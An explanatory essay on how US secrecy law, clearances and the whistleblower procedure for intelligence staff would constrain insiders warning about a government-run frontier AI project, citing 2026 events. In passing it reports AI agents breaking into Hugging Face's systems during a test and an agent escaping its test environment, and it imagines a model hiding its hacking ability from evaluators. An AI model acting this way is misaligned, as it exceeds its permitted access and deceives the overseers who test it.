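# Whistleblowing under national-security secrecy if frontier AI becomes a state project

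## Secrecy, clearances and the prospect of a state AI project

Whistleblowing means reporting danger or wrongdoing from inside an organisation to someone who might stop it. An employee who does this in an ordinary company risks dismissal or a lawsuit. On a secret government programme, they can also risk prison if they give the warning to the wrong person, even if it is accurate.

Much of what the public knows about the dangers of artificial intelligence comes from staff at the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2026 some resigned and published their reasons, some signed open letters and some talked to reporters. Each of these is an insider alarm, meaning a warning of danger or wrongdoing, by any route, from someone who works on the programme. A state project is frontier AI development that a government runs, or directs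 closely enough for the work to be classified, regardless of who employs the staff. Much of the same knowledge would be an official secret in such a project. There was no public sign of one in the United States in December 2026, so any account of how it would treat its staff is an inference from American secrecy law and the record of older secret programmes.

### How official secrecy works

Classified information is information the government has formally marked as harmful to national security if disclosed. Officials choose among three levels according to the harm they expect: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. In a hypothetical state AI project, they might mark a list of the offices using a model Confidential, the model's success rate against a foreign power's networks Secret, and the method behind that success Top Secret. Because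 officials make these decisions, an engineer has no authority to release a classified test result, even if they think it is harmless or that the public urgently needs it.

A person needs a security clearance to read any of this. A clearance is an official finding that someone may be trusted with classified information, and the executive can withdraw it. Investigators look into applicants' debts, drug use, criminal records and foreign ties, and interview people who know them. A researcher with a brother in a foreign ministry might wait many months for an answer or be refused. An agency or contractor has to sponsor the application, so the clearance depends on having a job, which the holder soon can't keep without it.

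To read a classified document, a person needs both a clearance at its level and a need-to-know, meaning that the document is necessary for their own work. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who improves a model's coding would have no right to read the results of its biological-weapons tests. For the most sensitive work, officials add compartments, subdivisions open only to individually approved people, whatever their clearance. During the Cold War, an analyst with a Top Secret clearance could not look at spy-satellite photographs without separate admission to a compartment code-named Talent-Keyhole. These restrictions would probably make it harder for insiders to raise alarms. If a danger shows up only when someone compares results from two compartments, very few people may be in a position to notice it, and they may not be allowed to tell their closest colleagues.

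The last step is a nondisclosure agreement, which everyone must sign before getting access and which binds them for life, even if they resign. People who enter intelligence compartments also promise to submit their writing for official review before they publish it. In 1977, Frank Snepp, a CIA officer who had signed such a promise, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed nothing classified. In 1980, the Supreme Court still let the government take his earnings from the book because he had skipped the review.

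Company confidentiality agreements look similar to government secrecy agreements, but a company usually responds to a breach with dismissal or a civil suit. Giving classified information to someone not entitled to receive it, such as a reporter, is an unauthorised disclosure, which the government can prosecute.

### Four degrees of state control

A government can acquire frontier AI without buying a company. In the loosest arrangement, an agency pays for access to a model as it would for other software, and a few cleared engineers may install and maintain it on secret networks. The agency's data are classified, but the research that produced the model is not, and nearly everyone at the company still works under company rules alone.

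Under a classified contract, the agency pays for secret work, such as adapting a model to intercepted communications. The contract comes with a written specification of what is classified. The company needs government approval to hold classified material, and each person on the contract needs a clearance. Employees who work only on the public chatbot do not sign a secrecy agreement with the government.

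Emergency direction goes further because the company cannot decline. The main instrument is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of other business and demand information from them. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests. That requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reporting rule did not require any researcher to get a clearance. Emergency powers of this kind compel production or information, but the work becomes secret only if officials also classify it.

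The most extreme possibility is a single government-run project. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The US Army ran it, but industrial contractors and the University of California employed much of the staff. In an AI version, almost everyone with technical knowledge would need a clearance, and people who failed to get one would have to leave or move to peripheral tasks.

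Secrecy law first applies when a company takes a classified contract, and at that stage it binds only the researchers working on that contract. It extends to the researchers who train or test the company's main models when officials classify the main line of research. A government-run project would almost certainly do that from the first day. A classified contract or an emergency order could also do it if it covered enough of the work, though whether officials may classify what a company develops with its own money is a harder legal question. Ownership is a poor guide to whether secrecy law applies, because a company could stay privately owned while most of its scientists were bound by lifelong government secrecy agreements.

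### Where matters stood in December 2026

On the public evidence, the American companies were still selling to the government or working for it under contract, and few binding rules applied to them. On 29 September their leaders signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. Its formal name, according to MeriTalk (2026), a news site on government technology, is the White House Accord on Superintelligence Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities, and Trump described its principles as "morally binding". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order of the same day adopted as the administration's official term for AI, so the term in an office's name is not evidence of a new kind of programme. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, and existing programmes and partnerships with industry continued as before, according to The Vanguard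 USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

Five days after the accord, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to an Associated Press article in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's appointment matters for secrecy because the Director of National Intelligence sets government-wide policy on clearances and oversees the intelligence agencies' compartments. According to Hindustan Times, the charter provides for three vice chairs, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and gives the group 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the cost of excessive regulation.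 Counting from 4 October, the report is due around 1 February 2027.

In public, Clayton has sounded more like a regulator than the manager of a secret laboratory. He pointed to the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve. In October, according to MeriTalk, he said Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". His task force is considering mandatory incident reports from AI developers. These would give officials the company's account, but an employee who thought that account false or incomplete would still need another way to reach officials.

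The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division, which oversees prosecutions for leaking classified information. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the founding memorandum, which lists the targets as foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud "or other unlawful conduct". That wording doesn't single out employees who warn the public. But if AI research became classified, an unauthorised disclosure would be unlawful conduct, and the division that handles such cases would already be on the task force.

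Congress had passed nothing by early December. On 30 November the heads of several laboratories asked again for limits, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios report. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving the government authority to block training runs or releases. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only giants, not startups, can afford. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on careers and global risks, sees some indications of large majorities for protecting AI whistleblowers, but he warns in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives.

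A power to block a release would leave the companies in private hands. Others want the state to take them over, for conflicting reasons. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the security case in its November 2024 annual report. It recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. The commission's reason was the race with China, which would give such a programme an obvious motive for secrecy.

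The democratic case for nationalisation starts from distrust of the AI companies' owners. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left to oligarchs. He attacks a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. He reads the figure as permission to harm up to that many. This is a harsh reading, because a threshold for one power of intervention doesn't make smaller harms lawful. His complaint about secrecy is stronger. He writes that most people have "no visibility into the labs" and can only guess whether the staff are building an extinction machine or taking part in a fraud. But a classified project would give the public even less information, so nationalisation would address this complaint only if the resulting body operated openly.

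In *AI's power boom needs a public safeguard*, Kim takes as his precedent the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal corporation that has run dams and power stations since the 1930s. He also describes proposals for "golden shares" that would let governments veto corporate decisions when public safety is at stake. A golden share alone would not put anyone under a secrecy agreement.

Opponents of a state AI project object mostly to government control itself. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or even public ownership, in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth, and that the United States should refuse them for AI. In July, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize*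 (2026) mocked politicians who had called Democrats socialists and were now giving the federal government stakes in private companies. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that AI is a security matter, but argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a Manhattan Project for AI would alarm China and invite sabotage, because rivals would not let one country pull ahead unchallenged. If they're right, a government that went ahead anyway would have strong reasons to hide its progress.

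### How insiders raise the alarm now

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned around the beginning of October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*), a method he thought unfit for systems this capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He also asked for new science, before anyone builds much stronger models, to make sure that they choose safely when nobody is watching. OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down" (quoted in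 Mint, *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*).

Robinson's essay rested partly on incidents that OpenAI had already made public. The worst came in July, when the company's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal security test. In a state project, officials could have classified the incident. Robinson could still have resigned, and reviewers might have let him publish a general complaint about culture, but possibly without the evidence for it.

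The second case is less clear. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had publicly voiced alarm while working there. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. A news site had published design details of Astra, OpenAI's newest model, which reportedly showed less of its reasoning than earlier models. OpenAI searched for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company. OpenAI fired them a week later.

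OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information and that their opinions had nothing to do with their dismissal. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes at length from the company's statement of 9 October, which refers to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described and denies that the company has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluation group.

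The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI systems for danger, when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI fired him for how he communicated with METR, and that OpenAI put nothing in writing. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email, and that she had asked it to remove that access nearly a year before. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to the news site.

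OpenAI has not said publicly what it believes the three disclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether it punished a real breach, used a minor one as a pretext, or made a mistake. Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, noted that the company had not even claimed to have told them what the further breach was. The effect on colleagues is clearer, though the evidence comes from the dismissed researchers. Korbak, one of the three, says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns.

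The three researchers could still speak publicly, and within about a week they had published a letter to OpenAI's safety committee and disputed the company's reasons on social media. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 October twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with 11 sets of questions about the dismissals and the company's security. If the designs of Astra had been classified, the researchers would have been suspected of unauthorised disclosure. Federal agents might have been the ones asking about their phones, and a public rebuttal that touched on the designs could have been a further offence.

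The House Democrats' letter also says that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to a New York Times report cited in the letter. The lawmakers wrote that OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it replied in August to an earlier letter from Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who led the group. If the testing had been secret government work, anyone who gave a newspaper that story would have risked prosecution, and most of the twenty lawmakers might never have learned of the warnings.

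## How frontier AI research would become classified, and who could still see it

No American law makes AI research secret simply because it is dangerous. A government that wanted secrecy would have to use powers that Congress and earlier presidents created for military and intelligence files, nuclear weapons and patents. Each of these powers covers only some AI work.

### The control test in Executive Order 13526

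Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, governs most classified information, and in late 2026 there was no public sign that it had been replaced. According to the Obama White House's *21st Century Government*, an official may classify information only when four conditions hold. The official must have classifying authority. The US government must own, control or have produced the information, or someone else must have produced it for the government. The information must fall into one of eight categories. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably cause.

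Frontier AI would easily fit the order's categories of classifiable information, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems, and weapons of mass destruction. The requirement of government control is harder to meet. The order defines control as an agency's authority to regulate access to information, and a company that trains a model with its own money on its own computers has given no agency that authority. President Carter's 1978 order generally barred officials from classifying the product of private research until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. The present order has no such provision, so a government lawyer might argue that a company under close federal direction is already under federal control, but that reading would be open to challenge.

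Officials have easier ways to meet the condition. They can pay for the work, so that the results are produced for the government, or buy the rights to a model. They can supply classified data for training, after which any log that reveals the data is classified too. They can also test the model themselves and classify their findings. None of this needs a new law, although Congress would have to fund a large project.

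The order can also restrict information before anyone has classified it. A contractor's employee who produces information they believe should be classified must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. An engineer on an AI contract who saw a model do something alarming could come under that duty the same day.

### Restricted Data and the Progressive case

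Nuclear-weapons information follows a different rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to generate energy. This information is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment it exists, whether or not the government owns or controls it. A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home would create Restricted Data. In 2001 the Department of Energy applied the rule to a laser method of enriching uranium that a private Australian company had developed.

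The main court test came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had pieced together the working principle of the hydrogen bomb from published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants. When *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, prepared to print his article, the government asked a federal court to stop it. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March. He recognised that a mistaken injunction would seriously damage press freedom, but he thought publishing the article might help bring about a nuclear war.

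The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a Madison newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on the bomb. The letter contained much of the same information as the article. The government dropped the case, *The Progressive* printed the article in November, and prosecutors charged nobody. One trial judge had accepted the born-secret rule in a preliminary ruling, but no appeals court has decided whether Congress may make a private citizen's own deductions secret.

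The Restricted Data rule could cover particular results from a language model, but it would not cover the model itself just because it was as dangerous as a bomb. Since 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American arsenal, to test whether its models reveal nuclear-weapons information. A transcript in which a model produced a workable weapon design would probably be Restricted Data.

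In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a plan based on more than 100 interviews, Harris and Harris (2025) concluded that the Department of Energy would probably have to oversee a national AI project. Even then, the project's AI research would be classified under the ordinary executive order unless it revealed nuclear secrets. Congress would have to amend the Atomic Energy Act to make all frontier AI born secret. The rule could then cover university researchers and start-ups with no government contract, and the constitutional question from 1979 would return.

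### Patent secrecy

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private inventions. Defence agencies may inspect patent applications, and if one decides that publication would harm national security, the patent commissioner must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, and officials can keep renewing it. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the patent and spend up to two years in prison. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. He protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months.

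The Invention Secrecy Act would do little to hide AI research, because it applies only when someone seeks a patent. AI companies can keep their most valuable training methods as trade secrets instead. A secrecy order covers only the invention described in the patent application, so it would not normally stop an employee from reporting that a model had failed a safety test.

Without new legislation, the executive order is the only one of these powers broad enough to classify a whole research programme, and it works best once the government has funded or taken charge of the research.

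### Why the ban on hiding wrongdoing rarely helps

Under the executive order, officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency. They also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security.

Suppose an engineer on a state project finds a report describing how managers skipped a mandatory safety test before connecting a model to a military network. The report is embarrassing and describes a violation, but it also describes the network and the model's weaknesses, which gives an official a legitimate reason to mark it Secret. The ban on classifying information to conceal violations or embarrassment depends on the official's purpose, so the engineer would have to show that the official meant to conceal them.

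The engineer can challenge the marking. The order encourages people with authorised access to bring good-faith challenges, requires agencies to protect them from retribution, and lets them appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. But the report stays classified during the challenge. The procedure excludes documents submitted for prepublication review, so an employee who has drafted a public warning can't use it to contest the reviewers' cuts. The order also gives no one a right to enforce the ban in court. An employee who decides alone that the marking is improper and gives the report to a journalist has still made an unauthorised disclosure.

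Congress thought excessive secrecy was common enough to pass the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which President Obama signed in October 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The law relies mainly on training and audits, which would not help an engineer who needed to release a single report quickly.

### The evidence behind a warning

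Some AI test results are already secret. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By then, the office had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The Pentagon had just agreed with seven AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

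On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Companies can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

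Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges that publishing a benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. She objects that secrecy also hides the results from the public, many of the people who defend private infrastructure, and possibly the model's own developers if they lack clearances. A Semafor columnist, in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, is less concerned. He concedes that nobody approves medicines by secret methods, but thinks a government would want to keep early knowledge of cyber capabilities private anyway.

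The rules for the tests have also been hard to obtain. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages and include the seven-page text of the voluntary framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The office claimed three exemptions for that text, covering classified information, internal deliberations and information protected by other statutes, so an outsider can't tell how much of the framework is classified. A White House spokesperson had already said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal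 agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

For now this secrecy covers only the government's tests, not the company's own tests of the same model. In a state project, the company's records would probably become classified as well. An evaluation result shows what a model can do. An incident report, such as one on an AI agent that broke out of its test environment, also shows which defences failed. Training logs show how a model was trained and how much computing power was used. Officials could find a security reason to classify any of these.

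A safety assessment draws on all of them and inherits their classification. Under the order, anyone who summarises classified information must carry its markings into the new document. If an engineer quotes one Secret test score in a ten-page warning, the warning becomes a Secret document, and the engineer can keep it only on an approved system and show it only to cleared people. Removing the score may not be enough, because officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts that together reveal something sensitive.

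The order offers a partial remedy. Authors must mark which portions of a document are classified, and if only a small part is, they should put it in a separate addendum where practicable. The engineer might therefore write an unclassified page saying that the project should stop, but an uncleared reader would have to take it on trust because the evidence would be in the addendum.

### What each person would know

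General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, enforced a strict need-to-know rule. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women sat at control panels and kept meter needles within a set range. They didn't know that their machines were separating uranium for a bomb, so they couldn't reveal it. The rule did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with wide access at Los Alamos, from giving the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb.

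The Manhattan Project's secrecy also hid a serious danger from the people closest to it. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later described how his colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and saw workers handling uranium solution in ways that could start a chain reaction. The managers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought they would never have that much in one place. Nobody had told them that water slows neutrons down, which makes a much smaller amount dangerous, and the army wanted to keep it that way. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, sent Feynman to say that the laboratory could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there understood the problem. The army gave in, and engineers redesigned the plant.

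The staff at Oak Ridge could not have raised this alarm because they did not know there was anything to report. A visitor who knew the physics raised it after he happened to see the tanks.

A state AI project could divide its staff in a similar way. One team might test each new model's hacking skill while another watches the model at work inside an intelligence agency. If the score fell, the testers would take it as good news. The second team would see the model carry out attacks that should be too hard for a model with that score, but wouldn't know the score. Only someone with both results could suspect that the model was hiding its ability during tests. If the two teams were in separate compartments, that person might be a senior manager under pressure to meet a deadline.

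How far classification restricted staff would depend on who ran the project. At Los Alamos the army separated working groups and monitored contact with the outside world, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), yet Oppenheimer held a weekly meeting where scientists heard what other divisions were doing. Sella Nevo, who led a study on protecting AI models at the research institute RAND, told AI Frontiers that most of a laboratory's staff would not need to work in a secure facility. In his view the strictest rules should apply only to the small groups who work directly on the most advanced models. Most employees could then work much as before, but the strictest rules would cover the people who see most closely how the models behave.

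### The case for secrecy

People who propose such restrictions worry about theft, with good reason. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Mint described both cases in an article on calls for more scrutiny of foreign nationals at AI companies.

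Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for government-grade security in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wants to protect models' weights and what he calls algorithmic secrets, the methods for training better models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and they contain everything a model has learned, so a spy who copies the file that holds them gets the result of years of work. He thinks stealing the algorithmic secrets could help China as much as a computing cluster ten times larger. He says thousands of people had access to the most important secrets when he was writing, although perhaps only dozens at each laboratory needed the details of any one breakthrough.

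His plan would put all research staff in a SCIF, a sealed facility for compartmented information, and run the models in data centres with no outside connection. Staff would undergo extreme vetting and constant monitoring. They would have "substantially reduced freedoms to leave", and there would be strict limits on what each group knew. He argues that only a government can provide this level of security, partly because only a government can threaten people with prison for leaking.

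Aschenbrenner also presents security as a condition for safety. If the United States were one or two years ahead, it could spend months making a powerful model safe. If theft cut the lead to a month or two, both countries would race ahead without taking that time. His historical example is Enrico Fermi, who reluctantly withheld measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. German scientists, with nothing to check their own faulty measurement against, chose scarce heavy water instead. Some historians give a different account, in which another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the error to impurities, but army officials still judged pure graphite too expensive. The argument about lead time doesn't rely on this example, but it assumes that the leader would use the extra months for safety.

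*America's Superintelligence Project* is by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security. They believe American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). Much of their evidence comes from unnamed interviewees, and they have blacked out parts of the published text, so readers can't check how strong it is. They propose investigating applicants' travel and where their relatives live, monitoring staff communications, and having employees hand over personal phones and laptops for inspection. They would also move research away from cities, partly because local records and freedom-of-information requests can reveal sensitive details of a site.

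Researchers told Harris and Harris that some insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. If so, a project would have to control whom its researchers talk to as well as secure its files. The same controls would also apply to a researcher who wanted an outside opinion on a disturbing result.

The Harrises still want decision-makers to hear directly from technical researchers, "including whistleblowers". They report that some laboratories filter what they tell the government and try to stop staff from talking to officials. Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo criticising OpenAI's security before the company fired him, allegedly for leaking.

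The risk of theft is a stronger reason to classify some records than others. A rival who steals the weights has the model, and one who steals a training method can build something similar. A report that a model disobeyed its operators would seldom help anyone copy the model, although the details might help an attacker manipulate it. Officials could classify the weights and methods while leaving many safety findings unclassified. They would set this out in a classification guide, which specifies what staff must mark and at which level, but a cautious official might find it simpler to classify everything.

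### Who would be shut out

Security clearance requirements would change who works on frontier AI before anyone reported a concern. Background checks can take years, according to AI Frontiers, and some applicants must also take a polygraph. A company that moved quickly to classified work would have to exclude many of its researchers while investigators completed the checks. The Harrises consider the existing process too slow and suggest private background checks, with an executive order that would let laboratories dismiss people based on the results.

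Foreign-born researchers would face the greatest difficulty. The Harrises quote an estimate from one unnamed senior researcher at a leading American laboratory that "well over 50%" of researchers at such laboratories were born abroad and that a large share were Chinese nationals. AI Frontiers cites a more systematic figure from the think tank MacroPolo, that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China. That figure covers researchers worldwide and defines origin by where they took their first degree. Among those working at American institutions in 2022, MacroPolo found that 38 per cent had Chinese first degrees, slightly more than the share with American ones.

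Naturalised citizens can hold a security clearance, but non-citizens generally can't. The main exception is a Limited Access Authorization, which lets a foreigner with rare skills see some information up to the Secret level but no Top Secret material or Restricted Data. The Harrises want to expand it aggressively so that a project could hire foreign talent. Without such a change, a state project could lose many of the people best able to recognise that something was going wrong. Foreign-born researchers who did get in might have more to fear from speaking up. One with parents in Shanghai, for example, would know that investigators already had a reason to doubt them.

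Outside experts would lose access too. METR and similar groups can now tell a journalist or a member of Congress whether an employee's warning makes sense. Hickok points out that academics, journalists and smaller companies cannot learn how the government sets its classified threshold or whether the threshold is applied consistently. If the models and logs were secret as well, outside experts could still comment on a warning in general terms but could not check it.

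The government can give outsiders security clearances. JASON, a group of cleared academic scientists, has advised it on secret technical questions since 1960. Its members can tell officials that a warning is sound, but they can't show the public the classified evidence. The government can also classify what scientists say without permission. During the *Progressive* case, the Department of Energy classified a letter in which four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to Senator John Glenn that the government's statements in court had revealed sensitive information about the bomb.

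## The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act, step by step

Someone who works on a secret programme and wants it stopped can lawfully tell few people. The most powerful outsiders they can tell are members of Congress, who control the programme's money and don't need security clearances. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 (ICWPA) sets out how staff of the intelligence agencies can take a complaint to Congress. It applies to employees and contractors of the 18 organisations in the intelligence community, including the CIA and the NSA, so it would apply to a state AI project that one of them ran.

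The 1989 law that protects most federal whistleblowers excludes intelligence staff. In 1998 Congress concluded that the lack of any procedure for them might have kept information from its intelligence committees, according to *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), a history written for Congress's research service. Lawmakers borrowed a phrase from the agencies and declared that Congress has a "need to know" about alleged wrongdoing inside the agencies. Despite its name, the act set out a procedure for complaints but did not protect people who used it properly from reprisal, meaning punishment at work, including loss of a clearance.

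### What counts as an urgent concern

The procedure is open only to complaints about an "urgent concern". According to DeVine, the term covers "a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or executive order, or deficiency" in how the government funds, manages or carries out an intelligence activity. The problem must be a matter of national security and "not a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters". The term also covers lying to Congress about an important fact concerning such an activity, deliberately withholding such a fact from Congress, and retaliating against someone who reported an urgent concern.

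Suppose an NSA analyst on a state AI project believes that the United States should not build AI agents that attack foreign networks. The analyst could not use the ICWPA to take this to Congress, because it is an opinion about policy. If the analyst discovers that managers told the intelligence committees a model had passed a safety test it had failed, the complaint clearly fits the definition of an "urgent concern", because it concerns a false statement to Congress. It is less clear whether the definition covers a dangerous model when nobody has lied or broken a rule.

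### From the inspector general to the committees

The analyst starts with an inspector general, an official inside an agency who investigates waste, abuse and illegality with some independence from its head. The analyst can choose the NSA's own inspector general or the inspector general of the intelligence community, whose office covers all 18 organisations. The complaint has to be in writing. Under the current statute, the intelligence community's inspector general must help an employee write it or, if that isn't feasible, make a written record of a spoken complaint.

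If the analyst files on 1 March, the inspector general has 14 calendar days, until 15 March, to decide whether the complaint appears credible. That is too little time to fully investigate a complicated programme, so the inspector general judges only whether the allegation is believable enough to pass on. If it is, the inspector general sends the complaint and supporting material to the head of the agency, or to the Director of National Intelligence if the intelligence community's inspector general is handling the complaint. That official has seven more days, until 22 March, to forward them to the House and Senate intelligence committees, and may add comments.

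The complaint therefore passes through an official who may be its subject. An agency head who decides that a complaint creates a conflict of interest returns it to the inspector general, who sends it on through the Director of National Intelligence or, for four Pentagon agencies, the Secretary of Defense. DeVine traces this rule to the statutes on the CIA and on agency inspectors general. He cites no equivalent for complaints about the Director of National Intelligence that are filed with the intelligence community's own inspector general.

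If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, or doesn't pass it on accurately, the analyst may take it to the committees directly. The analyst must first send the agency head, through the inspector general, a statement of the complaint and notice that they intend to contact Congress, and must get instructions on how to do so securely. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), an employee may contact the committees only if he or she "obtains and follows" the director's direction.

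This condition has a reasonable security purpose. A committee may need to arrange a suitable room and check which of its staff have been admitted to the right compartment before any discussion starts. But the law sets no deadline for the instructions, and an analyst who asks for them and hears nothing has not met the condition, however long they wait. They would also struggle to get a court to hurry the agency, because the statute bars judicial review of actions officials take under the procedure.

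Congress can still learn that a complaint is stuck. Anyone who has filed one may tell a member or staffer of either intelligence committee that the complaint exists and when they filed it. They may not describe its contents without the instructions. The intelligence community's inspector general must also immediately notify the committees of any dispute with the Director of National Intelligence that the two cannot resolve.

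Congress usually changes the procedure through the intelligence authorisation act, which it passes in most years to set policy for the agencies. The act for fiscal 2010 created the office of inspector general of the intelligence community and, in general terms, forbade reprisal against people who complain to the office. It also allowed the Director of National Intelligence to halt an investigation by the office to protect vital national security interests, but required the director to explain the decision to the committees within seven days. A presidential directive in 2012 and laws passed in 2014 and 2018 made the protection from reprisal more specific and extended it to contractors.

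### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

On 25 July 2019 President Trump spoke by phone with President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine. On 12 August an intelligence official filed a complaint alleging that Trump had pressed Zelensky to investigate Joe Biden, then a candidate for president, and Biden's son. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community, decided within the 14 days allowed that the complaint appeared credible and was an urgent concern. He sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, on 26 August.

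Maguire had seven days to forward the complaint. He first asked the White House Counsel's Office whether executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some communications from Congress, covered the call. He later testified that its lawyers told him the privilege covered much of the complaint, and that he concluded he could not send it.

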